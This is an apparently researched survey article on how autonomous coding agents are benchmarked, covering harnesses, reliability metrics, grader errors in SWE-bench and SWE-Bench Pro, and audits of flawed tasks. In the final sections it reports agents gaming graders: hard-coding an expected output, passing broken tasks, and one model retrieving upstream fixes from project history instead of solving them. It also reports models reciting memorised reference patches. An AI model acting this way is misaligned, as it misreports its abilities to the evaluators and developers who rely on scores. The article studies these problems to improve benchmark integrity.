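# Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents with Simulated Users, Program Execution and LLM Judges

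## What is evaluated when a coding agent is tested?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and checking the output until it hands back finished work. Developers use such agents to fix bugs, add features and reorganise code, often without watching each step. Researchers test an agent by giving it tasks under controlled conditions and grading the results. A benchmark is a set of such tasks with a grading procedure, and an agent's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves.

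AI companies quote coding agents' test scores when they release a model, and engineering teams consult them when they choose a product. The scores depend on the model, but also on the program that runs it, the machine the agent works on, the wording of the tasks and the method of grading.

### The parts of an evaluation

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bug-fixing conversations, illustrates its method with an application that exports dates one day early because its code converts the time zone twice. For example, if an invoice is stamped 09:00 on 14 March in universal time and the customer's clock is seven hours behind, the first conversion correctly gives 02:00 on 14 March. The second subtracts another seven hours, so the exported file shows 13 March. The customer will find that only some of the dates in the file are wrong, because an invoice stamped 20:00 moves back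 fourteen hours to 06:00 on the same day.

A *task* built on this bug starts from the *repository*, the project's folder of code with its history, as it was just before the developers fixed the problem. The agent receives the repository and a written instruction. The benchmark's designers withhold a set of tests and the *reference patch*, the change the project's developers made. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a task also includes a container image, the names of the tests that count, and a verifier, a script that installs the hidden tests, runs them and reads the output. Tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, have a similar structure. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists their four components as an instruction, a container, a test suite and a worked solution.

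The container, or *sandbox*, is an isolated computing environment in which every attempt starts afresh. Chen, Tworek and colleagues built one for safety in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), because programs written by a model may be faulty or malicious. An agent also installs packages and runs tests in the sandbox, so limits on memory and time affect what it can finish. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found that scores on one version of Terminal-Bench differed by 6 percentage points between its most and least generous resource settings.

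A language model on its own only produces text. The *harness*, sometimes called a scaffold, is the program around it that supplies the standing instructions, offers tools such as a command line or a file editor, carries out the model's requests, returns the results and trims the conversation when it grows too long. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are harnesses that developers use at work, and mini-SWE-agent is a minimal one that gives the model only a command line. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "evaluation harness" for the separate infrastructure that launches the attempts, records them and adds up the grades.

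One attempt at one task is a *trial*. In a trial on the date bug, the agent might search for the export code, notice that two functions both shift the time, delete one of the shifts, run the tests it can find and write a closing message. The *trajectory* is the full record of the trial's messages, commands and results. The *patch* is the set of code changes that the agent submits. A *grader* examines the patch, the trajectory or the final state of the system, and returns a verdict. It must check more than the closing message, because an agent can write that the export now works when it does not. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent's message "Your flight has been booked" counts as a success only if the reservation exists in the database.

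### Three sources of evidence

Most coding benchmarks grade by running the code. For the date bug, a test exports the 09:00 invoice and checks that the file shows 14 March. Execution-based grading takes few resources, is repeatable, and shows whether the program behaves as the tests specify on the inputs they contain. It does not show whether another developer could maintain the change, or whether the person who asked for it had to explain the problem four times.

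To evaluate the conversation as well as the code, a test can use a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the person who wants the work done. On the date bug, it might open with "The export looks off", blame the page template, and describe the wrong dates only when the agent asks. The conversation then gives evidence of whether the agent can find out what somebody wants, and how much effort this takes from that person. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much correction the simulated user has to supply and reports it separately from the correctness of the final code, since two agents can produce equally good code after very different amounts of help. A grader still has to decide whether the code is right.

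An *LLM judge* is a language model that assesses whether, or how well, the agent's work meets the request. Given a patch for the date bug, a judge could report that the agent removed the duplicate conversion, or that it left the duplicate in place and added a day to every date to compensate. Judges can assess requirements that no test covers, such as writing clear code or following a style instruction. They can give different verdicts on the same work, and Anthropic advises teams to use deterministic graders where possible and to calibrate judges against human experts.

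Benchmarks combine simulated users, program execution and LLM judges in different proportions. UserSWE (Wu et al.) runs the tests after every turn of the conversation and uses a judge only for what the tests don't settle. In SWE-Together, a judge with access to the test results inspects the repository, checks a fixed list of goals and gives the final score.

### False acceptance and false rejection

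Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Graders miss this standard when they reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones.

A *false acceptance* occurs when a grader passes incorrect work. Suppose the agent adds a day to every exported date. The 09:00 invoice now correctly shows 14 March, so the test passes, but the 20:00 invoice, which was already correct, now shows 15 March. If no test includes an evening invoice, the benchmark records a success.

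A *false rejection* occurs when a grader fails correct work. Suppose the agent deletes the second conversion and every date in the file is now correct. But the project's developers had moved the conversion into a new function, and the hidden test calls that function by name. The name wasn't in the instruction, so the agent had no reason to use it, and the test fails.

Judges can make both errors. One might accept the day-adding patch because of a persuasive closing message, or reject the correct patch because it does not resemble the reference. A simulated user can also cause a false rejection by leaving out a requirement that the tests check. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases among the failures it audited. Because false acceptances raise a score and false rejections lower it, the two can offset each other, so a plausible average is poor evidence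 that the individual grades are sound.

### A short history of the benchmarks

HumanEval (Chen and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for coding benchmarks with 164 hand-written problems, each calling for one short Python function. Chen and colleagues' model solved 28.8% of them with a single sample per problem. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) moved to whole repositories, with 2,294 tasks drawn from bug reports and feature requests in 12 Python projects, and the best model that year resolved 1.96%. OpenAI published a screened subset of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. The top entry had reached 76.8% by September 2025 (Martinez and Franch, *What's in a Benchmark?*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew support for the subset in February 2026, citing contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures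 frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then reported that frontier models had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% on that benchmark's public tasks in eight months. The best system solves 99.4% of the repaired version of October 2026. Terminal-Bench began in May 2025 with 80 hand-made tasks. Its maintainers revise it continually, and for version 4.0, in August 2026, they removed tasks that the latest models solved every time. Simulated users came to coding from customer-service benchmarks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had a language model play a shopper or an air traveller, then compared the final database with the correct one. Several coding benchmarks adopted the idea in 2026. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) changed the requirements from round to round, Raghavendra and colleagues gave the simulated user access to the agent's files, SWE-Together and UserSWE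 drew on records of real sessions, and *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, 2026) added a checker for the simulated user's own messages.

### A score belongs to a model in a harness

Leaderboards often rank these results by model name, which hides the effect of the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports older results for Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified that range from 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 72.7% in the vendor's own harness. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different sources. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, made a more controlled comparison by testing two configurations of one harness with the same model on the same 169 tasks. Lewis limited the context window, the amount of text that the model can take in at once, to 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). One configuration kept the whole conversation in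 order and produced 43 complete solutions. The other produced 72; it shortened old tool output as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested whether a better harness adds several points to any model's score. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest usable tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on most of the rest. Unlike earlier comparisons, theirs also included reruns of the same model in the same harness with nothing changed. On the hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning. No harness led consistently across the models, though some pairings stood out. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, and it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points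 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set.

Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on their 642 tasks. GLM-5.3's score differed by 0.9 points between its best and worst of three harnesses, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5.

Lewis's large gain is compatible with these small ones. When the context window is very small, how the harness handles old output determines whether the model still has the information it needs. When the window is large, most capable models do about equally well in any competent harness, and the exceptions for one model do not predict those for another. A gap of a few points between two single runs may therefore be noise, and a real gain may not carry over to another model. Cost varies more. In Liu and Han's runs, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another.

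In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) recommend publishing token use, waiting time and the full harness specification alongside any comparison of models. Dan and colleagues assign each score to a "system", meaning a model, its reasoning-effort setting and its harness.

### Success once and success every time

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Two measures account for this variation. *Pass@1* is the average share of tasks that the agent solves in a single trial. *Pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the share that it solves in all k trials.

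If an agent attempts ten tasks twice and solves six in each run, but only four in both, its pass@1 is 60% and its pass^2 is 40%. It solves two other tasks only in the first run and two only in the second, so it solves eight at least once. Its pass@2 is therefore 80%, where *pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in k trials.

With more than k trials per task, evaluators can use all of them. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials on a task, the estimates, averaged over tasks, are

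$$\text{pass}^k = \text{mean}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \text{mean}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The first expression counts the groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. With three successes in four trials, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the task contributes 50% to pass^2. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would give 56%, and this shortcut overstates reliability on average. Chen and colleagues showed that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is also biased.

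Pass^k, the share of tasks an agent solves in all k trials, falls faster when failures are spread evenly across tasks than when the same tasks fail every time. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task in any trial drops to 36% at k = 2 and about 2% at k = 8, while an agent that always solves the same six tasks in ten stays at 60% for any k. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single trial and about 25% in all eight trials. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so much of its failure was concentrated in particular tasks, and the rest varied from trial to trial.

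Pass@1 matters most to a developer who reads each patch and can send it back. Pass^k is the better guide for a job that edits code overnight with nobody checking. Pass@k suits cases where something, such as an existing test, can pick the good attempt out of many. The score of Chen and colleagues' 2021 model rose from 28.8% to 70.2% when any success in 100 samples counted. Measuring reliability takes repeated trials, which are expensive. The harness comparisons that Liu and Han reviewed ran each pairing of model and harness only once or twice, which is too few to show how reliable an agent is.

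## How does running the code produce a score, and how often is the score wrong?

Most benchmarks that grade by execution follow SWE-bench. Each of its tasks comes from a pull request, a set of changes that a contributor proposes and a project's maintainers review. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), SWE-bench's designers kept only merged requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Each request therefore supplies the instruction (the text of the issue), the reference patch and the hidden tests.

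### From a patch to a verdict

Before any agent attempts the task, the designers add the new tests to the repository as it stood before the fix, then sort the tests by running them with and without the reference patch. A *fail-to-pass* test fails without the patch and passes with it, so it detects the bug. A *pass-to-pass* test passes both times and checks behaviour that the fix should not change. For the date bug in the previous section, the check on the 09:00 invoice is fail-to-pass, and a check on the file's column headings would be pass-to-pass.

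The agent never sees these tests. When it submits a patch, the grader applies the patch and the new tests to a clean copy of the old repository, runs the test files and records each result. Let R be the old repository, T the changes to the tests, p the agent's patch, and F and P the sets of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The patch resolves the task if and only if

$$\text{for every } t \in F \cup P:\quad t \text{ passes on } R + T + p.$$

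The score is the percentage of tasks for which the agent's patch passes every test. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but fails one of two hundred tests scores the same as an empty patch.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so F and P leave out tests in all other files (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*). A patch can break a feature whose tests are in another file and still count as resolved.

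### Other signals from the environment

A grader can also compare the output of commands, check a database or read a log. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, the agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. An agent wrote the behavioural tests, and the designers kept a test only if the original program passed it and a dummy program failed it. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the grader reports the fraction of tests that the rebuilt program passes, but counts a task as resolved only if the program passes every test.

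UserSWE runs its tests after every turn instead of only once at the end, so the results can show which message led to the fix and whether a later request made the agent break it again.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten benchmarks that use such signals. They checked each for outcome validity, which means that a positive result shows the agent completed the task, and task validity, which means that completing the task requires the ability being tested. Seven of the ten had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity.

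τ-bench grades mainly by the final database. Some of its simulated travellers ask for things the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct database is then the one the agent started with. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returns at once without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, against 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Repeating the trials is no protection here, because the idle agent does the same thing every time and its pass^k is 38% for any k.

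CVE-Bench tests attacks on web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent inserts a SLEEP command into a database query and learns about the data from the delay in the reply. The grader searched a log for the word SLEEP, which appears there even if the database never executed the command. This error overstated success by 32.5 percentage points.

Scores can also be too low. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer use, and some of its checks depend on particular elements of live web pages. Changes to those sites after the benchmark's release broke 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks and made one agent's score on those 46 tasks 28 points too low.

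### Memory, time limits and repeated runs

The results of all these checks depend on the machine that runs them. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench, which has two causes. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), the engineers compared six resource settings and found that giving a task up to three times its specified resources mostly prevented spurious failures. At three times, the rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, while any rise in scores was small enough to be due to chance. With more resources than that, agents began to solve tasks that they could not solve before.

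The first effect is ordinary measurement error, and more memory removes it. The second changes what the benchmark measures. An agent that loads a whole dataset into memory will fail under a low memory limit and succeed under a high one, while an agent that reads the file in pieces succeeds under both. Two laboratories with different limits are therefore running slightly different tests under the same name.

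Time limits can have similar effects. Zhu and colleagues found fixed timeouts in the tests of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, so a correct patch may fail on a slow machine. OpenAI reported that some tests in the original SWE-bench failed only because of the operating system or Python version.

Sometimes a task will not run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%. The harness can also be at fault. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes several problems that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, found and fixed in its evaluation framework during the first large runs.

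Scores vary between runs even on a stable machine. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores for the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model always choose the most likely next word. They conclude that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

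Repeated runs average out this kind of variation. They do nothing for a test that gives the same wrong verdict every time.

### Wrong patches that pass

Zhu and colleagues illustrate false acceptance with a SWE-bench task from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Seaborn's PolyFit function, which fits a curve to points with coordinates x and y, mishandled missing values. The hidden test blanks out the same five rows in both columns, then checks that the curve matches the one fitted to the remaining rows. The patch from a system named IBM SWE-1.0 removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. It passes because the test's missing values are in the same rows of both columns.

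In real data they often don't. Take four rows in which y is twice x, with one value missing from each column:

| Row | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | missing | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | missing |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |

A correct function drops rows 2 and 3 and fits the curve to (1, 2) and (4, 8). The patched function keeps 1, 3 and 4 from the first column and 2, 4 and 8 from the second. Both lists have three entries, so the function raises no error and fits the curve to (1, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 8), even though (3, 4) isn't in the data. If only the first column has a gap, the function stops with an error on data that it should handle.

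Automatically generated inputs can have the same weakness. KernelBench tests code for graphics processors by feeding it random numbers and comparing the output with that of a trusted version. One of its functions subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If every random input lies between 0 and 1, the right answer is always zero, so a program that returns only zeros would pass. The benchmark also never varied the shape of the input or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues added tests and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

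Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. They took every passing patch from CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, which had resolved between 53.0% and 62.2% of the 500 tasks, and ran all of each project's test files on it instead of only those in the pull request. They ignored failures about coding style, and reran the relevant tests 20 times on the reference patch to exclude *flaky* tests, which pass or fail at random. Of the 877 passing patches, 68 broke something, an average of 7.8% per system. Counting these patches as failures lowered the resolution rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

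The project's own tests may also miss errors, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to write new ones. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the reference patch and asks for a test that passes on one and fails on the other. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference patch. These differences are not necessarily errors, since two developers can reasonably handle an odd input in different ways. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not settle the other 51.

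One of the wrong patches tried to fix a bug in sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When a user switched evaluation off, sympy raised an error about imaginary coordinates even if the coordinates were real numbers. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also let through coordinates that really were imaginary.

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the scores by a little over 6 points. This estimate assumes that wrong patches are spread evenly among the divergent ones. The true figure could be a good deal higher, because two thirds of the sample remained undecided. The errors also make it harder to compare agents. LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points, but the lead shrank to 2.2 when the researchers left out all divergent patches.

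Other researchers have tried to strengthen the tests. UTBoost (Yu et al., 2025) uses a language model to write more unit tests for each task, which exposed 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. Zhu and colleagues report that agents had passed about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without resolving the issue, and that correcting the verdicts changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

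Yu's next project, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), builds tests in two stages. First, a language model writes tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and removes details from them that only the reference patch would satisfy. Second, a program traces which lines of code affect, or depend on, the lines that the reference patch changed, and the model adds tests for any of those lines that no test executes.

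The second stage uses altered versions of the reference patch to find flaws in the tests. A model writes versions that still pass the original tests, and three models vote on whether each one behaves like the reference. If a wrong version passes the current tests, a model writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent version fails, a model loosens the test that rejected it.

Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. The top system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. On the same patches, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105. In the first stage, the model's initial tests caught wrong patches in 190 tasks, and filling the gaps in line coverage raised this only to 198. Adding the wrong patches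 raised it to 251. Line coverage may have helped so little because, as PolyFit illustrates, a test can run nearly all the relevant code and still lack the one input that separates a right patch from a wrong one.

The estimates of 7.8%, 11% and 19.8% come from different sets of patches and reflect different views of what counts as wrong. One of Yu and colleagues' examples is a change to the web framework Django. The reference patch converts a database password to text before passing it to another program, but the original test tries only passwords that are already text. Twenty-five accepted patches omit the conversion and would fail if the password were stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong because the other program accepts only text. A stricter reader of the issue, as they summarise it, could object that it asks for a refactoring and doesn't mention numeric passwords.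 The 7.8% is the firmest figure, because those patches break tests that the projects' own developers wrote. The 19.8% also includes behaviour that a careful developer might not have foreseen.

### Right patches that fail

A stronger test suite cannot show that the original tests were too strict. To find false rejections, someone has to review the failures and decide whether the agent or the test was at fault. OpenAI did this for two benchmarks in 2026, publishing the first audit on February 23 and the second, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, later that year.

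| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks under close review | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI investigators with a researcher's final judgment; separately, five engineers per task |
| Tasks judged flawed | 82 | 200 by the AI-assisted review, 249 by the engineers |
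| Share of the reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% and 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% and 34.1% |

The most common flaw in the first audit was tests that enforce implementation details, which OpenAI found in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks. In one of these tasks, the issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints when it draws diagrams. Type hints are labels that state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which is part of the developers' solution but isn't mentioned in the issue. A patch that does the same work in a function with a different name therefore fails before the tests check its behaviour.

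In another 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the instruction left out. For example, a pull request for sympy fixed three issues, but the task's description came from only one of them. Models often implemented the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI picked these tasks because a good model often failed them, and unfair tests are one cause of such failures, so flawed tasks were bound to be overrepresented. At least 16.4% of the whole set is flawed, because the 82 flawed tasks make up that share even if the other 362 tasks are all sound.

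That minimum is higher than the 5% to 10% of tasks that Brand and Denain estimated were flawed in June 2025. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. OpenAI's sample also contained tasks that o3 solved in some runs, and its reviewers may have used a different standard for invalid tasks. Looking only at tasks that no system solves misses those with unfair tests that agents sometimes pass.

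The second, broader audit used an automated filter to screen the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. For each flagged task, investigator agents worked inside the repository, running tests and examining the common failures. They needed access to the code because a vague instruction is fair if the surrounding files make the answer clear. Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, OpenAI found misleading instructions and tests that checked too little of the requested feature.

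Engineers reviewed the same flagged tasks and judged them more harshly than the agents did. They disagreed most over tests that check too little, which was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' for 4.1%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both totals leave out any flaws in those tasks. The filter also relies partly on records of failure, which makes it more likely to flag unfair tests than lenient ones. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

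*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives two examples of how such tasks arise. The developers of flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, wrote an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of", and their tests expected the wrong answers. They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails. In the other task, the developers only adjusted old tests to fit a changed type signature, so the requested feature is largely untested.

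A third audit estimated both kinds of error. Datacurve, a company introducing its own benchmark, DeepSWE, sampled 30 tasks from DeepSWE and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro, then ran ten model configurations three times on each task. An LLM judge decided whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of right ones, while DeepSWE's accepted 0.3% and rejected 1.1%.

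Datacurve had an interest in the outcome, the judge also makes errors, and 30 tasks is a small sample when one bad test can make the score wrong for every run of a task. Still, the high rate of false rejection fits what OpenAI's engineers found.

These rates make it possible to work out what the errors do to a score. If an agent's true success rate is s, the grader reports

$$\text{observed rate} = (1 - 0.24)\,s + 0.085\,(1 - s) = 0.085 + 0.675\,s.$$

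With these error rates, an agent that solves half the tasks would score about 42%, and a true difference of 10 points between two agents would appear as less than 7. Noqta (2026) reports that in the audit's own data, the best and worst models were about 30 points apart on SWE-Bench Pro and 70 on DeepSWE. Grading errors would shrink a 70-point gap only to 47, so the rest of the drop to 30 presumably comes from the tasks themselves. Noqta also writes that roughly a third of SWE-Bench Pro's trials receive the wrong grade. That figure looks like the sum of the two error rates, which should not be added because 8.5% is the share of wrong patches that pass and 24% is the share of right patches that fail. The overall error rate is between 8.5% and 24%.

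### How agents pass broken tasks

With these rates, even a perfect agent would score only 76% on SWE-Bench Pro. The best model in OpenAI's account scored 80.3%.

A pass rate of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. By OpenAI's own counts, fewer tasks than that are sound: 531 by the AI-assisted count and 482 by the engineers' count. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count and 105 by the second.

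The model passed broken tasks partly because some have tests that check too little to catch incomplete work. There are about 30 such tasks in the AI-assisted count and 69 in the engineers' count. Excluding them, the model still passed at least 26 or 36 broken tasks, depending on the count, even though the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading.

An agent can sometimes pass such a task honestly, for example by guessing a function's name from the project's naming conventions or by interpreting a vague request the way the tests require. The reviewers may also have labelled some workable tasks as broken. Both are likely in a few cases, but correct guesses should be rare when a test depends on a name or number that appears nowhere in the repository.

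A score can also be wrong because the agent has access to the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, and took this as a sign of contamination. OpenAI's probes found less contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could recite a complete reference patch. The bigger problem there seems to have been agents looking up the answer during the test. Cursor, a company that makes a coding editor, found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful runs. After Cursor sealed the project's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A retrieved fix contains the exact names that an overly strict test looks for. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, an independent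 tester, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the history.

Retrieval and lenient tests together could account for most, but probably not all, of the broken tasks that models pass. Only results for each task would show the proportions. The 73.0% that remained after Cursor's changes is close to the 72.6% of tasks that are sound by the AI-assisted count, but well above the 65.9% by the engineers' count.

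This makes the errors harder to correct, because the rate of false rejection depends on which agent is being graded. An agent that finds a copy of the original fix passes unfair tasks that an honest and equally skilled agent fails. If every agent failed the same unfair tasks, their scores would all be too low, but their ranking might still be correct.

### Repairs and their costs

The cheapest fix is to run all the tests a project already has, which would have caught the 68 patches that Wang and colleagues found in their first step. Writing new tests costs more, though not much. Yu and colleagues spent $4.98 for each task whose tests they strengthened, compared with $80 with UTBoost. Checking the new tests takes more work than writing them. The team checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the added tests enforced details of the reference patch, despite steps designed to prevent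 this. Leaving those tasks out lowers the share of rejected patches from 19.8% to 15.2%. The published 19.8% comes from corrected tests, but a team that skipped the manual check would have replaced some false acceptances with false rejections.

OpenAI favours new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation. Tests in a pull request check one particular change, and the people who wrote them could clear up any ambiguity in conversation. An author who writes the instruction and the tests together can make sure they match. DeepSWE takes this approach, with hand-written tests of visible behaviour. Its tasks are also larger. Datacurve reports an average of 668 lines for the reference solutions, compared with 120 for the changes in benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro.

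Such work is slow, and DeepSWE has only 113 tasks. Nor does the work guarantee quality. *Auditing DeepSWE* reports that four of the 113 reference patches fail their own tests. Running every reference patch against its tests before release would have exposed any fault present from the start, and repeating the run would catch any introduced later.

That check is part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues wrote for benchmark designers. Other items cover whether the grader accepts every final state that a successful agent could reach, whether it detects changes outside the task, and whether the agent can access the answers. Zhu and colleagues also ask designers to publish the score of an agent that does nothing, which would have revealed the problem with τ-bench with almost no effort. Using the checklist during the development of CVE-Bench reduced overestimation by 33 points.

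A checklist works best for finding faults in the software that runs the evaluation. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks on all ten items about task validity, including whether agents could solve each task, because every task came from a real issue with a real fix. The following year, OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks in it. A reviewer has to check each task individually to establish whether its instruction contains everything its tests require.

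Zhu and colleagues suggest publishing the likely effect of any errors that remain. If a share e of the verdicts is wrong, an observed success rate p₀ corresponds to an expected true rate of e + (1 − 2e)p₀. With 10% of verdicts wrong, an observed rate of 80% corresponds to an expected true rate of 74%. The formula holds only if pass and fail verdicts are equally likely to be wrong. Judging by Datacurve's figures, they probably aren't for SWE-Bench Pro, so a correction there would need a separate error rate for each.

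Reviewing tasks individually takes a great deal of expert time. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, about 5,100 reviews in all, and still missed the flawed tasks. The two audits of 2026 needed at least 828 and 1,430 more reviews. Agents can now do part of this work by running the tests and comparing many failed attempts before a person reads anything. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, however, agents flagged 49 fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, and missed lenient tests in particular. Agents could reasonably search every task, including those that models pass, and leave the doubtful cases for people to decide.

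Repairing a benchmark can make it sound but also leave it unable to rank the leading systems, because nearly all of them then succeed on it. The best system solves nearly every task in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The repairs do not explain the whole rise in scores, since the leading systems had also improved by the time V2 appeared.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. It would list audit results, hidden requirements that the tests assume and checks for leaked solutions, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For the original SWE-Bench Pro, that second score could cover the 482 tasks the engineers did not mark as broken. A system that scores much higher on the full set than on those 482 is doing unusually well on the broken tasks, and its trajectories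 on them are the first ones to read.

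## Can an agent score well without the skill the test is meant to measure?

An agent can pass a task without showing that it could do similar work elsewhere, such as in a company's private code. The model may remember the task or its solution from its training data. On the date bug, it could write out the developers' own fix without tracing how the date went wrong. The agent may also game the grader, which means satisfying the check without doing the work. For example, it could add a line that prints 14 March for the one invoice in the test.

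### Remembering the answer

SWE-bench takes its tasks from popular public projects, and many AI companies train their models on public code. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data, so researchers look for traces of the tasks in what a model writes. The clearest trace is the reference patch, or a detail from it that is not in the prompt.

OpenAI searched for such traces in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 prompted three models from different companies: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task description, the reference patch and the tests, and could adapt its prompts to the replies across 15 turns. A judge model labelled how much new information about the task each reply contained. Since GPT-5's prompts could reveal the answer, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks.

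All three models reproduced a patch or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one Django issue and named the right class and method, then wrote the new condition used in the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word from a patch to Astropy, an astronomy library. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identifier and produced details of the task's description and patch, including line numbers. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the audit shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

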